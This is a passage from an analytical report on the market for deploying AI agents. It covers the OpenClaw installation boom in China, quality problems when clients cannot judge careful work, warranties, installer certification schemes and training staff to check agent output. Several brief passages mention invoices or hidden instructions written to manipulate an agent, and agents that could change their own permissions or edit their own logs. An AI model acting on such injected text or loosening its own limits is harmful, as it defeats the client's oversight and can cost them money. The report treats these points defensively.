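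The most recent details about Ode's business come from Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), a French news summary written by AI agents, so they call for some caution. It says that Ode had several dozen clients in November and that most paid a fixed fee and kept ownership of the software. LogicGate, which sells risk management software, paid a few million dollars for an agent that cut the time to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or fewer. Fewer than 10% of clients paid performance bonuses, a share that Ode wants to raise. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* confirms that Ode is seeking more pay based on results and adds that such ventures are still working out how to charge clients and hire enough engineers.

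Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has announced plans to spend $1 billion on an organisation that would place thousands of engineers with customers, according to an August opinion article in TechRadar, *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*

### Consultancies, managed service providers and small specialists

The large consultancies partner with the AI developers and increasingly compete with them. In February 2026 OpenAI formed alliances with four of them to deploy its agents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini* (2026), McKinsey and BCG mainly advise a client's leaders on where and how to use agents, while Accenture and Capgemini connect the agents to the client's data and systems. OpenAI's engineers work beside them. Three months later McKinsey and Capgemini invested in the Deployment Company, which sells some of the same services.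 Anthropic relies on Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, among others, to serve the largest companies.

Smaller specialists are joining too. OpenAI (2026) put $150 million into a partner network in June, aiming for 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year. The head of the programme said it had as much room for AI firms of 100 to 150 people as for the big consultancies, according to CRN's *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners*. In November, *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud* (Haranas, 2026) reported that OpenAI had since hired several executives who ran partner programmes at those companies. OpenAI evidently expects other firms to do much of the selling and installing.

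A managed service provider runs a client's computers, networks and software for a regular fee. There is little public evidence of how many deploy agents or how well they do it. Trace3, a Californian firm and Anthropic partner, does deploy them, and its chief technology officer told Millward that Anthropic's products are critical to its automation projects. In principle, these firms suit the work that continues after handover because they already install updates for their clients. One engineer who reads the day's OpenClaw advisories can act on them for fifty clients at once. But a firm that is good at maintaining laptops and email may never have tested an agent against invoices written to manipulate it.

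The accounting firm with 40 staff would probably not interest Ode or Accenture. It pays suppliers perhaps £100,000 a month, so it could not justify a project costing millions. It would choose between its existing managed service provider, a small specialist and a freelancer. The clearest record so far is of freelancers, because thousands of people in China wanted the same agent installed at the same time.

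### The OpenClaw trade in China

Downloads of OpenClaw in China rose sharply from late January 2026, and people soon began selling installation on social media. City News Service's *AI Agent Tool Goes Viral in China, Sparks US$36,000 Installation Boom* (2026), published on 5 March, gives typical prices of 300 yuan for remote installation and 500 yuan for a visit. Some sellers charged up to 1,000 yuan for a session that included lessons and troubleshooting. A buyer in Beijing paid 499 yuan for a visit and a month's use of a model. The installer connected the agent to GitHub and to Feishu, a workplace messaging service.

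That installer had worked in internet operations and had no technical background. He started after seeing other people's advertisements and was soon getting several orders a day, mostly from people in film, media, finance and technology. Another seller claimed to have earned 260,000 yuan in a few days. That would have taken 520 visits at 500 yuan each, or 260 sessions at the highest price, so the seller either had a team or was exaggerating. Stories like this are also good advertising and may have drawn in more installers.

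People queued outside Tencent's building in Shenzhen for help installing OpenClaw, and local governments in Hefei, Wuxi and several other places announced policies to encourage its use, according to City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* (2026). But China's industry ministry warned that OpenClaw could expose users to attacks and data leaks if they left it in its default state or configured it badly, and the national internet emergency centre called the default security settings fragile. Experts at a state research institute added that even the latest security patches could not remove every risk.

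By 10 March people were advertising to remove OpenClaw, typically for 299 yuan. Users gave it up mainly because of the cost. An agent that keeps browsing, calling tools and consulting a model can use hundreds of times as many tokens (the units of text that model developers charge for) as a chatbot. Security was the second reason, and security failures sometimes added to the cost. Three days after installing OpenClaw, a programmer in Shenzhen woke up to a bill for 12,000 yuan because someone had stolen the key to his model account and used it.

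The market for removing OpenClaw may have been fairly small. *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* (Cao and Jiang) reports that "uninstall OpenClaw" was trending on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace, but the one seller whose sales it gives had completed just over ten removals. The research institute began work on standards for such agents the same week, covering user permissions among other things.

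These reports show that people would pay strangers to give an agent wide access to their computers, without evidence that the strangers knew how to do it safely. They do not show how many of the installations were insecure, since nobody inspected a sample. The programmer may well have installed OpenClaw himself. Still, 300 yuan could have paid for at most a fraction of the work in the accounting firm's eleven steps. A customer who saw the agent answer a message in Feishu would have thought the job was finished.

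Removal is just as hard to judge. Sellers promised to leave "no residual files", but deleting the program does not cancel the keys and permissions that other services have issued to it. Someone who had copied a key could keep using it. A careful seller would cancel every key and permission, but the customer could not tell from the screen whether this had been done.

### Why careful work is hard to sell

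The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not. His example was second-hand cars, but the argument also applies to agent deployment. Suppose a client cannot tell a careful job from a careless one at handover. The careful job costs the provider £10,000 and is worth £15,000 to the client. The careless job costs the provider £2,000 and is worth £3,000, because the agent works but is likely to cause an expensive loss later.

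If a job is worth £15,000 to a client when the provider is careful and £3,000 when it isn't, and half the providers are careful, a job is worth £9,000 on average. A client who can't tell which providers are careful will pay no more than that.

| | Careful job | Careless job |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the client | £15,000 | £3,000 |
| Cost to the provider | £10,000 | £2,000 |
| Provider's profit at a price of £9,000 | −£1,000 | £7,000 |
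| Client's gain at a price of £9,000 | £6,000 | −£6,000 |

Careful providers lose £1,000 on every job at this price, so they leave the market or become careless. Clients eventually notice that only careless work is on offer and will then pay at most £3,000. No careful jobs happen, even though clients would pay £12,000 for careful work if they could recognise it, and each job would create £5,000 of value for the client and provider to share.

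Careful providers could stay in the market if they did at least seven in twelve jobs (about 58%), because the average job would then be worth £10,000, enough to cover their costs. This arrangement would be fragile. If they did 60% of the jobs, the price could reach £10,200, and a careful provider would earn £200 per job while a careless one would earn £8,200. More careless providers would then enter the market, and the average value of a job would fall again.

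Clients in this example know that quality varies. Many of OpenClaw's buyers may not have known this, and a buyer who thinks all installations are alike picks the cheapest. A large bank can judge quality much better because its own security staff can examine the agent's permissions and try to attack it. The problem is therefore likely to be worst among small firms and individuals.

### How a careful provider could prove it

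**References** are familiar and easy to get, but they only help if earlier clients could tell whether their agent was secure. An agent can work well and still be easy to attack, as Bai and colleagues found, so a satisfied client may have an insecure agent. The referee may also have a stake in the provider. The Spanish bank BBVA is a founding partner of the OpenAI Deployment Company. One of its managers told the Wall Street Journal that an OpenAI engineer had helped raise the accuracy of a credit-risk tool from under 60% to 80%, as Zhao relates, but those figures don't measure security. A prospective client would learn more from an earlier client's list of failed tests, with the names removed, and a provider that tests seriously will have some failures to list.

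A warranty makes the provider pay for bad work. Suppose the provider promises £40,000 if the agent causes a serious loss within a year, and such losses follow 2% of careful jobs and 25% of careless ones. The promise costs a careful provider £800 on average and a careless one £10,000. At a price of £12,000, after deducting the cost of the work and the warranty, the careful provider makes £1,200 and the careless provider makes nothing, so only careful providers would want to offer it. These percentages are invented, and nobody yet has the data to replace them. The warranty also needs a clear definition of a loss, logs that can show the cause, and a provider that has £40,000, because a freelancer who couldn't pay could make the same promise at no cost.

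A certificate is useful when careless providers can't get it cheaply. If a provider could pass a £500 examination once and then do careless work at £12,000 a job, nearly all providers would take the examination and clients would learn little from the certificate. A certifier would need to inspect real deployments periodically and withdraw certificates often enough to deter careless work. It would also need some protection from the commercial pressure to please the providers who pay it.

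Clients can also pay for a check on the one job they care about. The accounting firm might hold back half of the £12,000 fee until a second specialist has tested the agent by attacking it, which would cost perhaps £1,500. The firm would still be £1,500 better off. It would have to find a specialist it could trust, but a two-day test is easier to specify and compare than a whole deployment. Anyone can do some checks without a specialist, such as asking for the table of permissions or trying to open the agent's control page from a phone that is not on the office network.

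**Secure defaults** improve careless jobs instead of identifying them. If the product came with safer settings that a hurried installer would leave unchanged, a careless job might be worth £5,000 instead of £3,000. The average would then reach £10,000, just enough for careful providers to cover their costs. This remedy needs a vendor willing to make its product slightly harder to set up.

### Should clients need a provider at all?

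Some of this trade exists only because products are hard to install safely. It would take much less work for one vendor to fix an unsafe default than for thousands of installers to correct it one customer at a time, and the fix would also protect people who never hire an installer. Vendors' work is also easier to judge, because researchers publish security advisories about products such as OpenClaw but not about the freelancers who install them.

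A vendor could go further and let the agent configure itself. An agent can read the documentation, find open ports and notice a password in a text file, probably more thoroughly than an installer who is short of time. Models that can break into a hardened test network should also be able to find many of the mistakes in a 40-person firm's settings.

But many important settings depend on facts about the client that no vendor has. A vendor can make access tokens expire, require a login for the control page and block all payments until someone allows them, but it cannot know that the accounting firm's invoices rarely exceed £2,000, or that the clerk phones a supplier before accepting new bank details. The safest default is to allow nothing, which makes the agent useless until someone decides what to allow. People who find that decision tedious may allow everything, much as some OpenClaw users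 seem to have opened a control page that was closed by default.

An agent could interview the staff and propose answers to these questions, but it should not be able to put those answers into effect alone, because an agent that can change its own permissions is not really limited by them. Bai and colleagues' agents were also easiest to attack during configuration work. It would be more sensible for a separate agent to draft the permission table and for a person who understands the business to approve it before the agent being configured starts work.

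Better products could replace most of what the 300-yuan installers sold, because safely connecting an agent to a messaging service is much the same task for everyone. They would also make the accounting firm's deployment cheaper, but someone would still have to work out what the agent may access. An employee could do this, if the firm has one with enough time and the confidence to refuse a partner's request.

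### The incentives of developer-owned providers

A deployment company owned by a model developer has a reason to recommend that developer's model. The OpenAI Deployment Company builds its systems on OpenAI's models. According to *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026), Ode's founders call their approach "Claude-first", meaning they use Anthropic's models where possible and rivals' models elsewhere. But a client might reasonably want the cheapest model for the task, or the one most resistant to attack, even if Claude could also do it.

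A developer-owned provider's incentive to encourage wider use of agents may matter more for security than its incentive to favour its parent's model. Developers charge for tokens, and agents use many of them, so the parent company can earn money from a deployment for years after its engineers have left. An independent provider that advises a client to use simpler software, or to give the agent less to do, risks only its fee, while a developer-owned provider also risks its parent's income from the model. Colin Jarvis, who leads OpenAI's internal team, told Ojstersek that a good engineer should ideally become unnecessary to the client, but the client would still need the model.

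Common ownership also has advantages. Jarvis's engineers report specific weaknesses to OpenAI's researchers, such as a model's difficulty translating a certain kind of old bank code, and ask for training data to correct them. An outside consultancy would have more trouble getting that attention. A model developer should also be careful to avoid spectacular failures, because the damage to its reputation from a disaster at a client bank would cost it far more than any single fee. Concern for its reputation is a weaker protection against giving an agent more access than it needs, which a client may never notice.

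Hiring a consultancy only partly avoids the problem. McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company own part of the OpenAI Deployment Company, and OpenAI considers a firm's sales as well as its technical skill when assigning partner tiers. A consultancy such as Accenture, which works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, has less reason to prefer one model, but it still earns more from a large deployment than a small one.

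Sometimes the client's owner also owns part of the provider. The Deployment Company's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, by OpenAI's count, and many are potential customers. An investment firm could therefore encourage a company it owns to hire the provider. The firm would usually lose more from a serious failure at the company than it would gain from the fee, so it has good reason to want the work done well. Even so, the company's managers may find it awkward to ask for competing bids.

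Clients can use developer-owned providers and still reduce these conflicts. They can ask the provider to quote for the task with a rival model, or with no model, and have someone who earns nothing from the deployment approve the permissions. Ode's clients usually own the software it builds, so they can change provider more easily later, but they would have to repeat the tests if they changed the model.

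Payment by results needs particular care. LogicGate's agent shortened customer set-up by at least 30 days, and a bonus for that kind of improvement would reward a provider for removing approval steps that slow the agent down. A client that agrees to one could also make it conditional on passing a security test and withhold part of it for a year in case the agent causes a loss.

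## Training and examining the people who do the work

A certificate is of little use to clients if careless providers can get it easily, so its value depends largely on what candidates have to do to pass. Model developers now examine tens of thousands of consultants, mostly on building with the developers' products. Two older schemes, one for people who install payment systems and one for people who help small firms with basic cyber security, have already run into problems that exams for agent deployment will probably face.

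### Anthropic's exams and partner tiers

Anthropic opened the Claude Partner Network, its programme for firms that deploy its models, in March 2026. By July it offered four credentials. Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* describes them as follows.

| Credential | Intended for | Subjects Anthropic names |
|---|---|---|
| Associate: Foundations | Anyone on a Claude project, including consultants and project leads | Practical, everyday use |
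| Developer: Foundations | Engineers | Claude's programming interface, tool use, agent development |
| Architect: Foundations | Solution architects | Designing and building agent systems |
| Architect: Professional | Architects of systems for large enterprises | Integration, governance, evaluation |

Pearson, a testing company, supervises the exams and checks each candidate's identity. Only members of the partner network can take the exams, but firms can join for free. The credentials count as certification in ANSI's sense because holders have passed an assessment, not just attended a course.

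Anthropic had certified just over 10,000 consultants by 3 June, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Gives Claude Partners New Hub, Services Tiers* (2026). Anthropic reported 36,000 in July and about 75,000 in late August, when CRN's *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion* reported that they worked at nearly 2,000 firms. Ten large firms have promised 200,000 certified people between them, including 50,000 at Accenture. By August about 42,000 companies had joined Anthropic's partner network, so fewer than one in twenty employed anyone who had passed an exam. A client whose provider calls itself a Claude partner should ask who will do the work and which exam they passed.

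Anthropic also sorts firms into tiers, and customers can look up a firm's record in a public directory.

| Tier | Certified people | Customers using Claude in live work | Public customer stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, across at least three regions | 15 |

Very little of this measures security. None of the four descriptions mentions it, although an exam on governance and evaluation may well cover some security. In late August Anthropic was still preparing partner training on Claude Security, its security product. The tiers don't measure security either. A customer counts towards the total whether its agent has four connectors or eleven, and public customer stories have the same weakness as any other reference. CRN reports that Anthropic also cares about the quality of deployments, but the published thresholds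 cover only their number.

Anthropic holds every firm to the same thresholds, which puts the smallest providers at a disadvantage. A specialist firm of three people could not reach even the Select tier, however good its work. The accounting firm with 40 staff might hire such a specialist, but would find it at the bottom of the directory, below consultancies that would not take the job.

Other developers' programmes have a similar emphasis. OpenAI's partner tiers, for example, depend partly on sales. Amazon's cloud business at least publishes a guide to its Generative AI Developer – Professional exam, introduced in late 2025, which shows that safety, security and governance account for 20% of the scored content. A client can infer that someone with the certification has studied these subjects, but a candidate could do badly on that part of the exam and still pass.

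ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers, offers a vendor-neutral credential called Advanced in AI Security Management, also from 2025. It is open only to people who already hold one of two established security qualifications. It suits someone who oversees AI risk at a bank better than someone who connects an agent to a ledger. Candidates in both the Amazon and ISACA exams choose among set answers and do not have to configure anything.

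### The installers who shared passwords

The closest precedent for certifying agent installers comes from card payments. Small shops and restaurants usually hired an installer to set up their payment systems, and the installer often kept a remote connection to update the system and fix faults. Many installers used the same username and password for all their customers, and some left the connection permanently open. A criminal who learned one password could get into the payment systems of all that installer's customers, and the owners might not have known the connection existed.

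In 2012 the PCI Security Standards Council, which the card networks had set up to run their security standard, started the Qualified Integrators and Resellers (QIR) programme. The council trained and examined installers, then listed their firms on its website. Gill Woodcock, who ran the council's certification programmes, said in *Changes Coming to the QIR Program* (Goodspeed, 2017) that installers had been making basic mistakes, such as leaving default passwords in place, which proper training could easily prevent.

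Few installers took part while the programme was voluntary. Visa recommended it in 2015 but "saw almost no shift", one of its directors told an industry conference in 2016. Visa then made the programme compulsory in the United States and Canada. Under its *New Small Merchant Data Security Requirements* (2015), the banks that handle card payments for merchants had to make sure that new small merchants used only QIR firms from 31 March 2016, and that existing small merchants did so from 31 January 2017. The rule covered merchants with up to a million Visa transactions a year, or 20,000 online.

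There were far too few qualified firms to serve the small merchants of two countries. The council's website listed 108 in mid-March 2016, two weeks before the first deadline, with a little over 200 qualified staff in total, according to Digital Transactions' *Enlisting Resellers in the Security War*. By that summer's conference, the number of firms had reached 242. Installers evidently enrolled because of the mandate, after a recommendation had failed to persuade them.

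Stewart's *A Small-Merchant Security Program Makes Progress, But Not Without Some Grumbling* reports that installers at the conference complained about the exam. One said that about 60% of the 250 employees his company had put forward had failed, with very little feedback on why. At $395 each for training and an exam, 250 people would have cost almost $99,000, and if about 150 failed, one resit each at $150 would have added $22,500. The council's representative agreed that the exam was difficult but said that often "the wrong people are taking the exam". Both may have been right. Many salespeople will fail a technical exam, but without feedback a company can't tell whether it sent the wrong people or taught them the wrong things.

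The price also discouraged small firms. The president of Postec, a reseller in Atlanta, told Digital Transactions that he had signed up 12 of the roughly 60 employees who worked with payment systems. He also said that someone who later installed a different program, such as one for managing orders, could change the shop's network and undo the qualified installer's work. An agent's configuration is just as easy to undo, for example when an employee adds a connector six months after handover.

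In December 2017, nearly eleven months after Visa's final deadline, Woodcock still blamed most breaches at small merchants on installers' mistakes with remote access. This doesn't prove the programme failed, because Woodcock did not say how many of those installers were qualified, and breaches can take months to come to light.

The council redesigned the programme in March 2018. The new course was shorter and focused on the causes of most breaches: insecure remote access, weak passwords and unpatched software. The exam moved online, the price fell to $100, and installers had to requalify every year instead of every three. *The QIR Program is Changing* (Goodspeed, 2018) explains that the qualification now belonged to the person rather than the firm, so installers kept it when they changed jobs. Merchants could also have their own staff qualify. Installers who had passed under the old rules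 kept their status until it expired. The resellers' trade association, many of whose members had complained about the cost, welcomed the changes in a statement that the PCI Security Standards Council (2018) published.

The redesign favoured training over selection. A $100 online exam will not keep out many careless installers, so a merchant learns less from the certificate. But installers who had never thought about shared passwords would learn to stop using them, and that may prevent more breaches than a stricter exam that few people take. The move from certifying firms to certifying individuals is harder to defend, because even if an installer knows that each customer needs a separate password, the employer usually chooses the remote access system and decides how the passwords are stored.

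### An exam with a client in the room

The UK's Cyber Advisor scheme, which started in April 2023, tests people more thoroughly. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) created it for small organisations that wanted the protections in Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, but had nobody who could put them in place. An advisor's work is much like what a deployment provider does for an agent. The advisor finds out what is missing, agrees the changes with the owner, makes them or guides the staff through them, and explains how to keep things secure afterwards.

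*Cyber Advisor Assessment* (2026), by IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the NCSC, describes the exam. The whole exam concerns one imaginary client, which in the sample case is a public relations company with three staff, where an apprentice looks after the computers and reads work email on a personal phone. Candidates have two hours for 12 multiple-choice questions and 10 short written answers, and they may look things up as long as they name their sources. The assessor then plays the client for about half an hour and asks the candidate to explain five to seven of their answers.

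In one sample question, the apprentice has read that the company should remove software it doesn't use, and asks how to work out which programs those are. The model answer suggests asking each colleague what they use their devices for and comparing the answers with a list of installed programs. It also points out some software that can probably be removed. A candidate who only sent the apprentice a link to the official guidance would do badly.

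An accurate answer earns 2 marks out of 5. It earns 4 if it is also in plain language or adds something useful, and 5 if it does both. Candidates need 75% across the written answers and the discussion, so someone who gets every fact right but writes in jargon and adds nothing useful would fail with 40%. They also need 80% on the multiple-choice questions, which means at least 10 out of 12.

The qualification lasts three years. To renew it, advisors must work with clients under the scheme, keep up their training and pass a 40-minute discussion of an imaginary client that has failed Cyber Essentials. They must also work for an approved firm, which needs its own security and quality certificates and at least £1 million of insurance. One IT company took about 12 months to meet all the requirements, according to The Cyber Scheme's *A Cyber Advisor Success Story*.

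The exam costs £600 plus VAT, according to The Cyber Scheme's *How to become a Cyber Advisor*. With the annual and joining fees listed in NI Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Advisor (Cyber Essentials) Scheme*, a firm with one advisor would pay about £1,700 in its first year and £850 a year after that, before the cost of its certificates. A consultant with steady work could recover that from a few clients, but one unsure of finding any might not bother.

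| | QIR before 2018 | QIR after the redesign | Cyber Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Training and a difficult exam | Shorter online course and exam | Questions, written advice and a role-played meeting |
| Price per person | $395 in 2016 | $100 | £600 plus VAT |
| Who qualifies | The firm, through its trained staff | The individual | The individual, who must work for an approved firm |
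| Renewal | Every three years | Every year | Every three years |

Growth has been slow, even though the NCSC paid for the first 100 assessments. The scheme had 94 advisors at 90 firms after a year, by IASME's count, and reached 100 advisors after 16 months. Nearly two years after the launch, Raywood's *UK Pushes Experts to Join Cyber Advisor Program* still gave the total as 100. The UK has 5.5 million small businesses, so that is one advisor for every 55,000.

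In The Cyber Scheme's *Celebrating two years of collaboration*, the scheme's operators call the low pass rate "one of the biggest hurdles". Experienced consultants often assume they will pass, then find they can't give simple, proportionate advice to a small firm. The scheme's lead at the NCSC also cites low awareness and doubts about whether the qualification brings in work.

Those doubts seem reasonable. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations earned a record 61,430 Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to June 2026, but that the UK has about 5.7 million small and medium-sized firms. Nearly three-quarters of the basic certificates were renewals, and organisations probably need less help to renew. So the market for advisors has been small.

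The scheme may soon grow. In November 2026 the government cut the price of Cyber Essentials by 75% for small and medium-sized businesses. Large companies that have signed a government pledge can refer their suppliers for free certification, and some of those suppliers will get a free security advisor, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). If the advisors come from this scheme, consultants will have more reason to pay for the exam.

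### Whether certified people prevent breaches

No published study appears to have measured whether either scheme led to fewer breaches. The Cyber Advisor scheme's supporters rely on customer surveys. Cyber Exchange's *NCSC Strengthens UK Cyber Resilience Through Cyber Advisor Scheme* (2025) argues that the scheme's efficacy "speaks for itself" because 95% of about 100 customers rated their advisor's knowledge as excellent. Customers who need an advisor can judge whether the advice was clear and helpful, but they usually can't tell whether it was right.

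A minister told Parliament in December 2025 that the government holds no data on whether organisations with Cyber Essentials had reported incidents (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The minister pointed instead to insurance data showing fewer claims from certified organisations. That evidence is about the certificate, which many organisations earn without an advisor. Careful organisations may also be more likely to apply for it, which could partly explain the fewer claims.

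Certification's effect on breaches is difficult to measure directly because breaches are fairly rare. Suppose 2% of agents that uncertified providers install cause a serious loss within a year, and certification halves that to 1%. A study would need about 2,300 deployments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Configuration mistakes are much more common, so they are easier to study. If 10% of uncertified providers' installations had a control page open to the internet, compared with 5% of certified providers', about 430 in each group would be enough.

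Anthropic could run such a study fairly cheaply. It has tens of thousands of certified people and records of its partners' live customers, and it could ask a sample of those customers for permission to inspect their agents. Clients would learn more from the results than from another count of certificates. But a poor result would embarrass Anthropic, so an insurer or a government agency might be more willing to publish one.

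### An exam for people who deploy agents

The payment council took six years to reduce its course to the mistakes that cause most breaches. Providers of AI agents could start with a short list, but they don't yet have the breach investigations that the council could draw on. The scans and user reports suggest some candidates: control pages that strangers can reach, tool servers without authentication, passwords in plain text, and agents that run on a manager's own login. People notice and report these mistakes, but others may cause larger losses. Whoever owns a scheme should therefore revise the list every year as losses come to light, and yearly requalification would help installers keep up with the changes.

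The exam should include a practical test of configuration. A candidate might receive a copy of the accounting firm's agent as the finance manager first installed it, with all eleven connectors and the power to release £50,000 a day, and have two hours to make it safe. The examiner could then run a fixed set of tests to check whether an outsider can open the control page, whether the bank refuses a payment to a new recipient, and whether the agent can edit its own logs. Software could do most of the marking, so the practical part need not cost much more than a written paper.

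A second part would follow the Cyber Advisor model. The assessor would play a partner at the accounting firm who is tired of approving payments and wants the agent to release anything under £500 without approval. A good candidate would explain the risk without jargon, ask how long the approvals take, and perhaps suggest one daily batch instead of several. A poor one would give in or just refuse. The assessor could also mention the clerk's habit of phoning suppliers about new bank details only if the candidate asked how the firm handles them, because Voroshilov's simulation suggests that missing one such rule can undo an otherwise good configuration.

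Candidates could use an AI agent during the exam, as they would at work. The agent could close an open control page, but candidates would still have to find out what the client needs. The Cyber Advisor exam already lets candidates look things up online for a similar reason.

This exam would be slower and more expensive than Anthropic's, and the Cyber Advisor scheme suggests that few people may take it. One solution is to have two levels. Everyone who installs agents would take a short, cheap course on common mistakes, and at least one person on each deployment would need to have passed the practical exam. A small provider could meet this requirement with one qualified person, whereas Anthropic's Select tier requires ten.

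The payment programme gives reasons for caution about when, if ever, to make such an exam compulsory. Suppose 100,000 small firms a year want an agent and a qualified person can oversee 20 deployments a year. The country would need 5,000 qualified people. If 60% of candidates failed, as at that one reseller, 12,500 people would have to sit the exam to produce them. Announcing a mandate before enough people had qualified would either halt deployments or lead everyone to ignore the rule.

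Waiting for volunteers doesn't work well either, as Visa found. A regulator or insurer could announce a mandate early but start it only once a set number of people had qualified, and publish the running total. Installers would then know that the qualification would bring in work, and clients wouldn't be required to hire qualified people before there were enough of them. Existing providers might try to keep the number low to delay the rule, so the announcement should also include a latest start date.

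### Teaching the client's staff to approve

A good configuration usually leaves some decisions to someone at the client. At the accounting firm, a partner releases each batch of payments. The bank's limits already block payments to strangers, but the partner still has to catch a wrong amount, a duplicate, or an invoice for work that nobody did.

The partner needs some practical knowledge, but doesn't need to know how a language model works. The partner should look at the original invoice, because a hidden instruction may have influenced the agent's summary, which therefore isn't evidence that the invoice is genuine. The partner also has to know what the firm ordered, or whom to ask, and follow the clerk's rule about new bank details. The partner must be able to reject a draft easily and stop the agent without waiting for the provider.

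Employees who approve payments also need the authority to delay them. A junior employee who gets a complaint every time a payment is late will soon learn to approve everything. The provider should ask the partners to agree in advance that a late payment is better than a wrong one, and to tell the staff so.

Training alone may not be enough to make people check AI output carefully. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. The half whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the half whose advice was correct.

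Some of that gap must come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice, since the study had no group that worked without a model. Diagnosis is also harder than comparing an invoice with an order. Still, these were trained professionals who knew the model could be wrong, and the errors appear to have misled many of them. A partner with a one-hour briefing would probably not do better.

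People who supervise agents also change how they do it as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined users of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

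That may be a sensible way to supervise a programming task, because the user is watching and can usually undo a mistake. It would not suit the accounting firm's payments, where the partner sees only the finished draft and may not be able to recover the money. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) also reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the requests may have been fine. To find out whether people are checking, someone has to give them requests they should refuse.

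The accounting firm could do this with planted drafts. It handles about 2,400 invoices a year, of which perhaps one is fraudulent. If the provider adds two false drafts a month, such as a duplicate or an invoice with an extra zero, about one draft in a hundred will be wrong. Airports similarly show screeners images of weapons that aren't in the luggage. The false drafts should name a test supplier that the bank will refuse to pay, in case one gets through.

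After a year the firm would have results for 24 planted drafts. If the partners caught 23 of them, the approval step is probably working. If they caught 12, the firm should change the step before blaming the partners, because they might have to open a link to see the original invoice, or the batch might reach them at five o'clock on a Friday.

The number of approvals also matters. Checking ten drafts a day at two minutes each takes a partner 20 minutes. If the firm grew and the agent produced 100 a day, careful checking would take more than three hours, and no partner would do it for long. The firm could then ask the bank to release regular fixed payments, such as the rent, automatically, so that the partner could concentrate on new suppliers and unusual amounts. A provider that adds approval requests to make an agent look safer may make it less safe, because people will read each request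 less carefully.

Other staff need some training too. The accounts clerk should keep entering a few invoices by hand each month so that the firm can manage if the agent stops. Everyone should know not to connect new tools to the agent or give it their own passwords, even to save time. New employees need the same instruction, but the provider will usually have left before they arrive. The finance manager, as the agent's named owner, would have to teach them, so at handover the provider should watch the manager train a colleague and correct any mistakes.

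## Certifying the firms that deploy agents

A careful installer can still do poor work at a badly run firm. The firm decides how many days each deployment gets, how staff store clients' passwords, and whether anyone keeps up with security updates after handover. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, found that 45% of surveyed IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems (Zorz, 2026, *EU cyber scores look healthy*). At its early 2026 rate, OpenClaw would collect about 540 security advisories in three months. The survey wasn't about agent specialists, but a small client might well ask an ordinary IT firm to look after its agent.

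Certifying the firm would let an auditor inspect these decisions. It would also be harder to run than an exam, because the auditor has to visit the firm, look at real work and come back later.

### Who checks whom

A certification scheme for firms needs an owner to write the requirements, a certifier to audit each firm and an accreditation body to check the certifier. Someone, usually the certifier, must also hear complaints and withdraw certificates from firms that no longer meet the requirements. The scheme owner may hear appeals.

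The UK already has a similar scheme for firms that run practice cyber attacks for their clients. NI Cyber Security Centre's *New scheme ready for Cyber Incident Exercising providers* announces the scheme, in which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sets the standard. Two partner bodies, CREST and IASME, assess the firms, monitor them and can remove them. A government agency that picks and supervises its own assessors can partly stand in for an accreditation body.

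Much of a scheme's rulebook deals with what happens after a firm or product passes. *Certification of EUDI Wallets* (2024), a draft scheme for the EU's digital identity apps, has separate rules for complaints, use of the certification mark, later surveillance, changes to the requirements and fraudulent claims of certification. Without an enforced rule on fraudulent claims, a freelancer could copy the certification mark onto an advertisement. Some schemes also involve the state directly in the riskiest cases. Staaf (2026), in *Combitech EUCC Scheme*, describes how one Swedish certifier works under the EU's scheme for technology products. At the highest level, the certifier needs prior approval from a public authority.

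For firms that deploy agents, most of these roles appear to be empty in the EU and the UK.

| Role | Who fills it for agent deployment |
|---|---|
| Scheme owner | No public body; model developers write rules for their own partners |
| Certifier | Several audit firms could do it, but they have no agreed requirements to audit against |
| Accreditation body | UKAS and its counterparts exist, but have no such certifiers to accredit |
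| Complaints and withdrawal | Model developers, for their own partners; otherwise the client relies on its contract |

No scheme owner has written requirements for firms that deploy agents, so the other roles in certification are empty too. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, can't judge whether a certifier is competent to apply requirements that don't exist. Anthropic's partner tiers have written requirements, but Anthropic also awards the tiers and sells the model that the partners install. AIUC-1 has a scheme owner and auditors, but it certifies agents rather than the firms that install them.

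### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

The most complete certification chain in AI so far is for management systems. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. A certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and checks records to see whether the organisation follows its own procedures.

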